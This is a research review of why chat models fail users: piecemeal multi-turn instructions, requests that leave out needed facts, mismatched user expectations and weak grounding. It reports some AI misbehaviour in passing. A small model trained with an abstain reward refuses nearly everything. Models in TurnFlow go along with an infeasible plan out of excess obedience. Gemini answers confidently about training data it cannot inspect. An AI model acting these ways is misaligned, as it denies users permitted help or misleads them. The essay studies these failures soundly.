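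Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to four behaviors. Models propose a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They keep building on that answer after new information has made it wrong. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those between. They also write long replies, which add more assumptions that the model may later mistake for things the user said.

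A further experiment shows how much an earlier conversation can lower a model's performance. After the last shard, the simulated user restated every requirement in one message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model averaged 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The researchers therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat.

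Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly. They took finished piecemeal conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points. The models in this study lost an average of about 19 points when instructions arrived in pieces, so removing their earlier replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

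The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change fixed 51% of failed conversations and made 15% of successful ones fail. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22 points, while those for writing code fell by 13, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful to build on. Deleting all old replies is therefore a poor general remedy.

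### Mismatched intent or weak models?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but dispute the diagnosis. Training for helpfulness, they argue, teaches a model to guess what a typical user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, so the model takes silence for agreement. They separate working out the intent from carrying it out:

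P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over the possible intents I

Suppose a model works out what the user means in half of its conversations, does the task correctly 95% of the time when it has, and never does so otherwise. It will succeed in about 48% of conversations, even though its skill at the task is intact.

Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the chat model. It follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful single prompts. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with about 91% for complete instructions. It recovered 57% to 62% of the loss in each of the three models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator added 20 points, while a summary of the conversation added 1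 and a system for storing and retrieving facts added 3.

The mediator works, but that does not show that the cause lies outside the model. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models cannot close the gap because the user has left out information. In this benchmark, however, the simulated user has supplied all the information by the last turn, and the mediator receives the same conversation as the chat model.

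Its rules also do not depend on the habits of a particular person. One is to treat users as dissatisfied until they explicitly approve a solution, and another is to collect the facts from the user's messages and ignore the model's. A better chat model could apply both without a mediator. The result is consistent with the model having the information but using it badly, which is close to the complaint that models follow instructions poorly.

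### Training models to wait

The standard reward for a correct answer may encourage models to guess too early, because a model that doesn't answer earns nothing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with a different reward, using reinforcement learning on whole simulated conversations. In some conversations, the user never revealed the last pieces of the problem. The model earned 1 for a correct final answer when the problem was solvable, and 1 for writing "Abstain" when it was not.

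Training began with complete problems and moved on to problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. The model advanced only when its average reward reached 80% of its reward on complete problems.

After training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its single-message score when instructions were split across several messages, up from 62.6%. This share rose most for database queries, from 60.6% to 81.4%, although the model was trained only on mathematics and code. It also recognised 73.4% of unsolvable problems, up from 33.5%.

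The balance between the two rewards was easily upset. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept 71.9% of its score when a tenth of the multi-turn training conversations were unsolvable, but only 27.4% when half were, because it had learned to abstain from answering nearly everything. A user would find that at least as annoying as a wrong guess. The training also does not teach the model to ask for missing information.

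In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a short running memory of the conversation instead of the full text. Training on mathematics problems also improved its answers to questions about long documents. The model outperformed models trained on the full history even when it was given the full history, which suggests that it had learned to pick out what mattered.

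### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still score lower when instructions arrive piecemeal, though perhaps by less. Jinnan Li's group, which ran the "Acknowledged" experiment, repeated the piecemeal test on all six tasks in 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.3, only 3 to 6 points more than the two newest models. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss.

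Liu and colleagues found no such progress. In their version, GPT-5.2 lost about 43 points and the older GPT-4o-mini lost 33. These losses may be so much larger because they used only the tasks with right or wrong answers, which left out summarising, the most stable task in the six-task study. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### Do the tests resemble real conversations?

Critics object that most of these experiments used simulated users instead of real people. The simulated users reveal one fact at a time and never say "No, that's not what I meant," although this kind of repair was the most common response to friction in the Claude conversations. So the tests may exaggerate how badly models lose track of a conversation.

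Laban and colleagues argue that they underestimate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies everything needed and never gives up or misunderstands. They also checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that reacts to each reply and can correct the model or point out a contradiction. When the researchers merged the user's messages into a single prompt, models succeeded on many conversations they had consistently failed. The problem therefore occurs even when the user reacts to the model, although this user was still a language model following a plan.

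Evidence from real people points the same way but is less controlled. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. However, follow-up questions may be harder, and no version of the test put everything in one message for comparison.

A second objection is that programs check things few users care about. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived, and Vasileva's scoring fails a 48-word reply to a request for 50 words, a difference many users would never notice.

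Models do far better on more ordinary requirements. *TurnFlow* includes scenarios that mainly require the model to track several requirements as they change. Each of the nine models passed 87% to 96% of these, compared with 48.4% for the best model on the format constraints in *ComplexIF*. Much of the gap probably comes from how unusual those format constraints are.

The models in *TurnFlow* struggled when they should have questioned the request. In one scenario, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows turn by turn into a system for several shops, and the user then asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. The correct response under the benchmark's rules is to reject the timetable. Models passed only about 25% of such scenarios, and they usually failed because they were too obedient. A real user might have been pleased with the plan, at least at first.

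Still, checkable requirements matter to users. In the GPT-3.5 study by Kim and colleagues, users rated failures of format, length and tone as slightly more severe on average than failures to understand their intent.

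## The view that requests leave out what the model needs

Many real requests leave out information the answer depends on, while tests of instruction following use prompts that include all of it. Nobody could tell from "a short summary for my boss" that the boss is deciding on a budget and needs to see the cost overrun. On this view, most failures begin with the request, and the result depends on how well users state what they want.

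### Could a person have understood the request?

If requests leave out what the model needs, people should struggle with them too. Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* by pairing 242 people online. One member of each pair, the sender, read a wordy description of a small task, such as counting the even numbers in a list, and rewrote it in simpler terms. The receiver saw only the rewritten version and answered four test questions about it. The researchers later gave the same text to GPT-4.

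Human receivers answered about 52% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 59.8%. The researchers compare GPT-4 with a human score of 58.9%, but that score averages senders and receivers. They also read a random sample of 100 descriptions. Only 45 contained all the information needed for both ordinary and unusual cases, and 33 contained none of it. GPT-4 averaged 3.24 correct answers out of four when the description had all the information and 1.85 when it had none.

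In one task, the receiver had to decide whether someone could pay an exact amount with a given number of $1 and $5 bills. A sender called these numbers "Small" and "Big" without explaining the labels, so no reader could have worked out what they meant from the text.

The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use. Senders were describing somebody else's task, and they answered only 66% of the questions correctly themselves. In 31 of the 100 descriptions, they described a related but different task. The user with the project report does know what the boss needs, but may know it so well that they don't think to mention it.

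### Habits from instructing people

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of why people write incomplete prompts. In the study, people without AI expertise used a prototype tool to design a chatbot by writing and revising prompts. They carried over habits from instructing other people, such as relying on instructions where examples of a good answer might have worked better.

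They also tried out ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing prompts systematically, and if a change seemed to work once, they assumed it would keep working. Because a model's output is partly random, chance alone can make a change look like an improvement.

Developers have since trained models much more heavily to follow plain instructions. Treating a model like a person should therefore cause less trouble now, but the problem with single trials remains.

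### Missing facts or the wrong words?

A prompt may fail because of its wording or its content. Programming students and their teachers often suspect the wording, particularly a lack of technical vocabulary. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations in *Substance Beats Style*, using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course.

In the original exercise, students saw the name and inputs of a function (a small program) and three to five examples of correct results, then described in English what the function should do. The model code-davinci-002 wrote code from this description without seeing the examples, and a program then checked the code against them. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or move on.

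To isolate the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues took each student's first and last prompts for each problem, 953 in all. They marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists and loops. Then they replaced one term at a time with another that students use, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two Llama 3.1 models wrote 200 programs for each version. Most of the 65 replacements had little or no effect. Replacing students' loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the results.

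To study the information in students' prompts, the researchers listed the facts, or clues, that a description of each problem needed. They followed 303 sequences of attempts across 33 problems. Final prompts that contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one.

One of the problems shows why the two kinds of change differ so much. The function has to calculate a grocery bill from a list of items, quantities and prices. A student told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results and multiply the total by the sales tax plus 1. In the first example, the groceries cost $14.43 and the tax is 7%, so the code returns 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401. The code fails because the expected answer is 15.44.

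- Suppose the student replaces "list" with "array". Both words tell the model how the groceries are stored, so the code would still return 15.4401. Across all prompts that mentioned lists, this replacement made no reliable difference to either Llama model.
- The student actually added a sentence asking for the result to be shortened to two decimal places. The new code returned 15.44 and passed every test.

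Replacing "list" with "set" lowered success rates because a set is a different data type in Python, so the new word changed the information in the prompt. Substituting a real synonym has much less effect, which agrees with the small average losses Laban and colleagues found when they reformatted complete instructions.

Students who kept rewording their prompts often got stuck. When a student's attempts led back to an earlier wrong result, they eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% otherwise. About 90% of the edits in these loops involved prompts with missing clues, yet three-quarters only reworded existing clues or changed their level of detail. Students broke out of 44 loops, 33 of them by adding a clue or giving more detail about an existing one.

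The evidence on the effect of missing information is weaker than the evidence on the effect of wording. Lucchetti and colleagues changed the words experimentally, but they only observed which clues students had included. Students who included every clue may also have understood the problem better. The researchers also chose the clues partly by reading successful prompts, which made successful prompts more likely to contain them. They write that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail", but 40% of the final prompts with missing clues succeeded.

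Some prompts failed even though they contained every clue. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a collection that also contained other bodies. The collection was named "planets", and the model wrote code that checked whether each item was in the collection, which was always true. Better wording or a better model might have prevented this failure.

### When users don't know what to call it

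People who need help with software may have no word for what they want, whereas the students could nearly always find some word for a list. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people without AI expertise tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as making an animated project timeline. Everyone used two assistants based on GPT-4. One was plain, and the other also searched the software's documentation and suggested improvements to each prompt, including a ready-to-use rewrite.

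Eleven participants struggled because they didn't know the software's terms for what they wanted. One asked about ways to "flip and move" graphics and couldn't tell whether the prompt, the software or the answer was at fault. In this case, not knowing the right term also left information out of the prompt. Although "array" and "list" identify the same thing, "move" doesn't identify which of PowerPoint's many animation effects the user has in mind.

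Only five participants used the suggestions. Others called them "not necessary" or "not useful" and found it faster to revise their own prompts. Seven were confident they already knew how to write prompts. Ten began with a general question like one they would type into a search engine. The two who broke the task into steps got the answers they wanted from the assistant that offered suggestions, but nobody completed any task in full.

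Better prompts would not have fixed every problem. When one participant described a zigzag movement, the plain assistant gave directions to a menu option that didn't exist. On the PowerPoint tasks, experts rated the accuracy of the plain assistant's answers at 37.5% and the enhanced assistant's at 64.4%. Participants' own accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two assistants, but with only 16 people the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some participants blamed their own unfamiliarity with the software when they couldn't apply the advice.

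### What models fill in, and how dependably

Users can leave some things out because models often guess them correctly, but Yang and colleagues found that these guesses are unstable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text if the prompt didn't ask for it. Across updates to two families of models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Users who have learned what they can omit may have to learn it again after an update.

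But stating every requirement can make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, so it missed about three per prompt. The smaller Llama 3.3 70B averaged 79.7%.

Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searched for the best set of requirements to include in a prompt. It raised Llama's accuracy by 3.8% while shortening prompts by more than 40%, and it was especially likely to drop requirements about format, which models tend to meet anyway. Developers can use such a program because they run the same prompt many times and can build a test for each requirement, but someone who needs a single summary has to guess which requirements to state.

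### Does training users help?

If missing requirements cause many failures, teaching people to state them should help. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training. One group practised writing requirements and got automated feedback on what was missing or wrong. For example, a learner who gave the wrong dimensions for a game board was told to check them. The other group received standard prompt-engineering training, which tends to emphasise tricks such as giving the model a role or telling it to think step by step.

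Participants wrote prompts for customised applications, such as a travel adviser, before and after training. Scores rose by 20% in the group that practised writing requirements and by 1% in the other. An automatic prompt optimiser, which rewrites prompts to improve them, could not close the gap. People who wrote better requirements also got better output. Output from the more advanced o3-mini reflected the stated requirements more closely than GPT-4o's did, so stating them still mattered.

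This is the best evidence that the skill can be taught, but the sample was small and the test closely matched the training. Participants inferred the requirements from examples of the application in use. The user with the report has no such examples and first has to work out what the boss needs. Ma and colleagues scored the quality of the requirements and the output, so we can infer little about satisfaction from their results.

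Other studies, with weaker designs, found smaller gains. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) compared three sets of guidelines. After training, participants wrote more successful prompts (η² = 0.083) and had better conversations overall (η² = 0.090). η² is the share of variation associated with training, so these effects are moderate. Results did not detectably differ between the sets of guidelines, and practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

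In *Prompt Coach* (2026), software developers worked with an automated tutor that taught by asking questions. Their average score for stating output requirements rose from 70.07 to 77.91. They also answered questions about their experience, including whether they would recommend the tutor to colleagues, but recommending the tutor is not the same as being satisfied with a chat model.

Two studies came closer to measuring satisfaction. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop in April 2024. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short social media post about a scientific article. They rated their own expertise with ChatGPT and how helpful it was on scales from 1 to 7.

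The share of journalists who supplied context in their prompts rose from 41% to 69%, and the journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72. However, their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, a change small enough to be due to chance. Expert scores for accuracy and depth rose for posts about one article and fell for posts about the other. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the journalists became more aware of the model's limits as they used it more. In the discussion afterwards, participants compared ChatGPT's writing to a "secondary school dissertation".

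Every journalist received the training, so the study cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of a second attempt. It also used a model that was already old. Still, it shows that people can come to feel more skilled without finding the chat model more helpful.

*The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared three ways of learning with AI in construction engineering and asked students to rate the experience. Guided prompting improved their ratings of functional qualities such as clarity, efficiency and dependability, but not of enjoyment or novelty. None of these studies randomly assigned users to training or no training and then measured their overall satisfaction with a chat model.

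### Knowing the subject

People may leave out requirements because they don't know the subject well enough to recognise what matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they specified exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce.

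The analysis counted a session as a verified success if firm evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user, showed that the user's goal was achieved. A session hit trouble if there was clear evidence of a problem, such as an error or a complaint.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
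| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Novices also gave up more often. When they ran into trouble, 19% of their sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Among all sessions that ran into trouble, the rate of verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts.

Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the model fairly well.

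Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and with users in the same broad group of occupations. But the link between expertise and success may partly result from how expertise was measured. The model rated expertise by how precisely users gave directions and by whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look less expert. The analysis also did not measure satisfaction directly, although it counted complaints as signs of failure and confirmation as a sign of success.

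### Whose job is it to supply the missing facts?

Telling people to write better prompts may blame them for a design fault. A chat interface shows an empty box, and the model accepts almost anything they type. This made some of Khurana and colleagues' participants confident in their prompts. Most participants ignored the advice in the interface, so a remedy that depends on users reading guidance will miss many of the people who need it.

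Users also have good reasons to write short prompts. Let c be the time it takes to state a requirement, m the chance that the model will miss it if the user doesn't, and f the time needed to notice and fix the omission. If the model always follows a stated requirement, stating it saves time on average only when

m × f > c

Suppose it takes 15 seconds to state a requirement and a minute to fix an omission. Stating a requirement then saves time on average only if the model would otherwise miss it more than 25% of the time. Listing 20 requirements would take five minutes, and most of that time would be wasted if the model would have met nearly all of them anyway. Each extra requirement can also make the model more likely to miss another, which this calculation leaves out.

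But by the same formula, it is worth stating the few facts that the model is unlikely to infer, especially when a mistake would be serious. If the user doesn't notice that the cost overrun is missing and the boss approves the wrong budget, f is far more than a minute. Ma and colleagues argue that such customised requirements are hard to predict, so people have to supply them. An optimiser can improve a prompt's structure and phrasing, but it can't supply facts from a meeting that the user hasn't mentioned.

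This reply establishes that the information has to come from the user, but a designer could have the product ask for it so that users don't have to work out what to provide. Allowing questions may not be enough, though. When Pickering and colleagues let human receivers ask senders for clarification, the receivers did no better on the test questions. Requests about a task's inputs and outputs led to useful clarification 61.5% of the time, but other receivers asked about irrelevant details. In a task about choosing two pieces of scrap wood for a door, one asked whether there was enough glue.

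## The view that users expect the wrong things

People decide what to put in a request partly by guessing what the recipient already knows. A user who thinks of the model as a capable assistant may not mention the boss's budget decision, because a capable assistant would know about it or ask. When the 120-word summary leaves out the cost overrun, this user sees it as a failure. Another user, who thinks of the model as a quick way to shorten text, adds the missing figure to the same summary and is pleased with the time saved.

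On this view, the two users react differently to the same reply because they expected different things from the model. Even a sensible user can expect the wrong thing, since users must predict what a model can do from very little evidence, and habits that work well for judging people can mislead them about a machine.

### What Siri's jokes led people to expect

In *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) gave an early and clear account of the gap between what people expect from voice assistants and what they get. They interviewed 14 regular users, ten of whom used Apple's Siri. All but one had started by playing with the assistant, often by finding jokes its developers had scripted.

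The assistant's jokes drew people in, but they also suggested a social intelligence that it didn't have. One participant, Denise, thought she might not be speaking clearly enough for Siri to understand her, and was surprised because, as she said of Siri, "she nailed the jokes though". Most participants made up their minds about the assistant after it had failed at an important task two to six times. Many then used it only for simple jobs such as setting reminders.

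Participants who described themselves as less technical tended to expect more at the start and to blame themselves when a request failed. More technical participants expected little, forgave failures and kept trying other commands. Google Now, which had less of a personality than Siri, gave its users more accurate expectations, and they treated it as a search tool. This comparison is only suggestive because the sample included just five Google Now users.

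A decade later, Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Disappointed with Siri*, were still studying the gap between expectation and experience. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month case study of an adult with Down syndrome, found that Amazon's assistant still depended on specific wordings and lost context between turns, both of which Luger and Sellen's participants had complained about. Chat models handle loose wording and follow-up questions much better, so these studies are better evidence of how expectations form than of how often chat models disappoint users.

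### Predicting a model's ability from a few replies

Nobody can try a chat model on every task, so users generalise from the replies they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this with a human generalisation function:

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a new question. The function gives the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer x correctly. Subtracting the person's earlier belief gives the effect of seeing the answer:

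Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 examples in an online survey, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, on the survey responses to predict the changes that did occur. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

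People's inferences could be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about how people divide extra income between spending and saving. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it could do a sum of small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The inference would have been reasonable about a person, since almost anyone who can answer the economics question can do the sum.

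A better model can produce more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who sees A's limits gives it only arithmetic, but a user who is impressed by B gives it all three subjects, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

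With 100 questions in each subject, A gets 100 right and none wrong, while B gets 200 right and 100 wrong. B is more useful if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and less useful if it does more.

The researchers tested eight real models in a similar way, using BERT in place of the users. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when errors counted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if at least 99% confident that it would answer correctly.

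However, the scores in that second test ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score mostly reflects users' confidence on questions the model got wrong, which works out to a little over 60% for all eight models. The test is therefore better evidence that people could not predict any of the models' failures than that larger models are more misleading.

### Judging difficulty by human standards

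In many of these mistaken inferences, people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a sample of people. ChatGPT solved 82% and the average person 67%. The share of people who failed a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

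Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a randomly chosen person's performance. They also lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem, and gained more after a success on a hard one. Similarly, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

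Projection also affects how people react when a model misreads a request. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had answered the wrong question. The answers were equally useless, but some came from mistakes a reasonable person might have made.

Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy and gets advice on where to install one. The advice doesn't help, but the confusion is understandable. Advice on brands of baby food would be equally unhelpful but would seem much stranger.

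Trust fell by 75% more among parents who saw the stranger kind of error than among the others. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. About 6 of them (1.3%) went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3%). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so one strange misreading was weak evidence about how useful the next answer would be.

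Users are sometimes right to expect models to find the same tasks easy that they do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that tasks people find easy are generally easier for models too. But even the larger and more heavily trained models were not fully reliable in any range of easy tasks. A model of that period might add two 50-digit numbers correctly but get 3913 + 92 wrong. Users who check only the answers that look difficult would miss such an error.

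All these results come from models that are now outdated. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But even those date from 2024, and hand-picked examples can't show how common a failure is. Errors in simple sums have probably become much rarer since then.

Users' habits may last longer than the models' errors. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, found that people overestimate how much AI helps with easy tasks. They misjudge what AI saves them rather than how accurate it is.

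Users of current models still ask for things the models cannot do. Limits on what Claude could do were a common source of friction in the Stanford study. Some of those users may have been testing the limits, but others presumably expected their requests to work.

### Habits from search engines and voice assistants

Users also bring expectations from older tools. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) relates this to functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the familiar uses of an object. In the classic experiment, people had trouble seeing that a box of tacks could also be used as a candle holder.

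The researchers recruited 540 people online and analysed data from the 450 who passed their quality checks. Each participant worked on one of six decision tasks, such as ranking three diets or judging whether employers should use AI in hiring. Before starting, participants reported how often they used ChatGPT, search engines and voice assistants, and what they expected ChatGPT to be able to do. They then sent it at least four prompts and marked whether each reply exceeded, met or fell short of their expectations.

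Older habits were visible in the prompts. The researchers scored how similar texts were in meaning, with higher scores for closer matches:

- People who used search engines daily or almost daily stayed closer to the wording of the assigned task. Their second prompts had a median similarity to it of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for people who searched less than once a week. They also changed less between their third and fourth prompts (0.30 compared with 0.15).
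- Frequent users of voice assistants wrote more like people giving commands, with fewer hedges and conversational fillers.
- Frequent ChatGPT users varied their requests more. The similarity between their third and fourth prompts was 0.23, compared with 0.33 for people who rarely or never used it.

Past use was only weakly related to what people expected. Frequent search users expected slightly less of ChatGPT at summarising, and frequent users of voice assistants expected slightly less help with decisions, with correlations of about −0.10. *LLM-Powered Conversational AI in Customer Service* likewise found that experience with existing chatbots had left people with modest expectations of newer ones. Low expectations may spare users some disappointment, but can also stop them from asking for help the model could give.

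After a reply that fell short, participants in the study by Liu and colleagues wrote longer prompts with more varied vocabulary, but took no more time to write them. The participants could have been trying to fix what was wrong with the prompt or only rephrasing it more elaborately, and word counts don't show which.

The links with satisfaction were weak:

| Measure | Correlation with satisfaction |
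|---|---|
| Average time spent writing a prompt | 0.192 |
| Share of replies that exceeded expectations | 0.169 |
| Whether the first reply met expectations | 0.159 |
| Whether the last reply met expectations | 0.147 |
| Share of replies that fell short of expectations | −0.143 |
| Number of prompts | 0.002 |

A correlation of 0.169 accounts for about 3% of the variation in how participants ranked on satisfaction (0.169² ≈ 0.03). Satisfaction was more closely related to the time people spent writing than to any measure of expectation. The design may have hidden a stronger effect, because most participants sent only four or five prompts and had three options for rating each reply. Experiments that change what people expect are a better test.

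The comparisons between groups of users also need some caution. Liu and colleagues did not assign participants their search habits, so frequent searchers may differ from other people in other ways. The paper also gives two sets of figures for past ChatGPT use, with 58% of participants using it less than once a week or never in one set and 37% in the other.

### Fluent and humanlike replies

Chat models write fluently about almost anything, including themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* gives the example of asking Gemini whether its training data included a particular book. A person usually knows whether they have read a book, but Gemini cannot look back at its training data, so its answer is no better informed than if the question were about ChatGPT.

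In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a humanlike presentation makes people misjudge a model. They told 117 participants to delegate mathematics problems either to a person or to an AI, and showed them after each choice whether the answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

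Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, while the other half saw a neutral "black box". After 60 rounds of practice, 34% of the first group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the second. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the first group and 73% of the second.

The mistake made little difference in this case. Over the final 20 problems, ten of each kind, the best policy would get 14.4 right on average, and giving every problem to the AI would get 13.2. Still, the experiment shows that presentation can change how people learn about a model even when they see the same results.

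Humanlike cues may also change how people react to a failure. In *Decoding the duality of GAI anthropomorphism and its joint effects*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate humanlike reasoning from a humanlike manner, such as a warm tone or a lifelike voice. They propose that a humanlike manner can partly make up for a failed answer, and they studied this idea through interviews and then experiments.

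A friendly relationship can have drawbacks, however. Companies often market AI assistants as partners or servants, and Huang, Laporte and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in *Falling out with AI-buddies*. When an AI partner failed, users blamed themselves. Their self-efficacy fell, and they became less willing to use the AI again. Drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn reduced these effects.

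These two ideas are compatible. A user may forgive a friendly model for a bad summary, conclude that they are bad at writing prompts, and stop using it for reports. A measure of how much they like the model might not reflect this at all.

### Does this view excuse weak products?

Critics can object that blaming "wrong expectations" is convenient for companies whose products don't work. Users can reasonably expect a voice assistant to recognise their voices, but four of the five women in Luger and Sellen's study found that theirs could not do so reliably.

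*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of bias in speech recognition systems, found that over 80% of participants expected the systems to understand them at least 75% of the time, which is a modest expectation. According to the study, marketing that promises "natural" voice interaction can lead people to blame their own speech when the system fails.

Companies also help create these expectations. Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, interviewed early adopters of AI assistants and devices, including the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin. Marketing had encouraged people to adopt the products, and many became frustrated or gave up when the products fell short.

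After Apple postponed its "more personalized Siri" in March 2025, commenters on TidBITS's *Apple Delays More Personalized Siri* (2025) argued about who was to blame. One asked when patient believers become "dumb followers getting played". Another replied that nobody should buy a device "purely because of a lightly described promised feature".

Supporters of the view can accept most of this. Calling an expectation wrong only means that it doesn't match what the product does, and whoever created the expectation may be at fault. Luger and Sellen put the responsibility on designers. They recommended that assistants reveal what they can do, that designers reconsider what jokes may lead users to expect, and that users learn about limits before a task visibly fails.

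Better products alone may not solve the problem either. In the example with two calculus models, the stronger model misled its user because the user could not have guessed which tasks it could and could not do.

The recommendation is harder to follow for a chat model than for a voice assistant with few functions. Developers can't list every task on which a model will fail, and a general warning that it makes mistakes applies equally to every task. It would not have helped the user with the project report, who needed to know that the model had no information about what the boss was deciding.

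## The view that neither side can check what the other understood

A colleague who didn't know what the boss was deciding would probably have shown it when asked for "a short summary for my boss", perhaps by looking puzzled or asking "For the budget meeting?" The user would then have explained before the colleague started writing. The chat model gave no such sign before it replied with 600 fluent words.

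Supporters of this view think users' prompts are no worse than what people say to each other all day. People leave things out because they expect to notice and fix any misunderstanding within seconds. A chat box with a model that answers immediately removes most of the ways to do this, so small omissions and wrong guesses grow into failed conversations.

### How people check that they have been understood

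*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people check understanding through grounding, the process by which a speaker and a listener try to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it.

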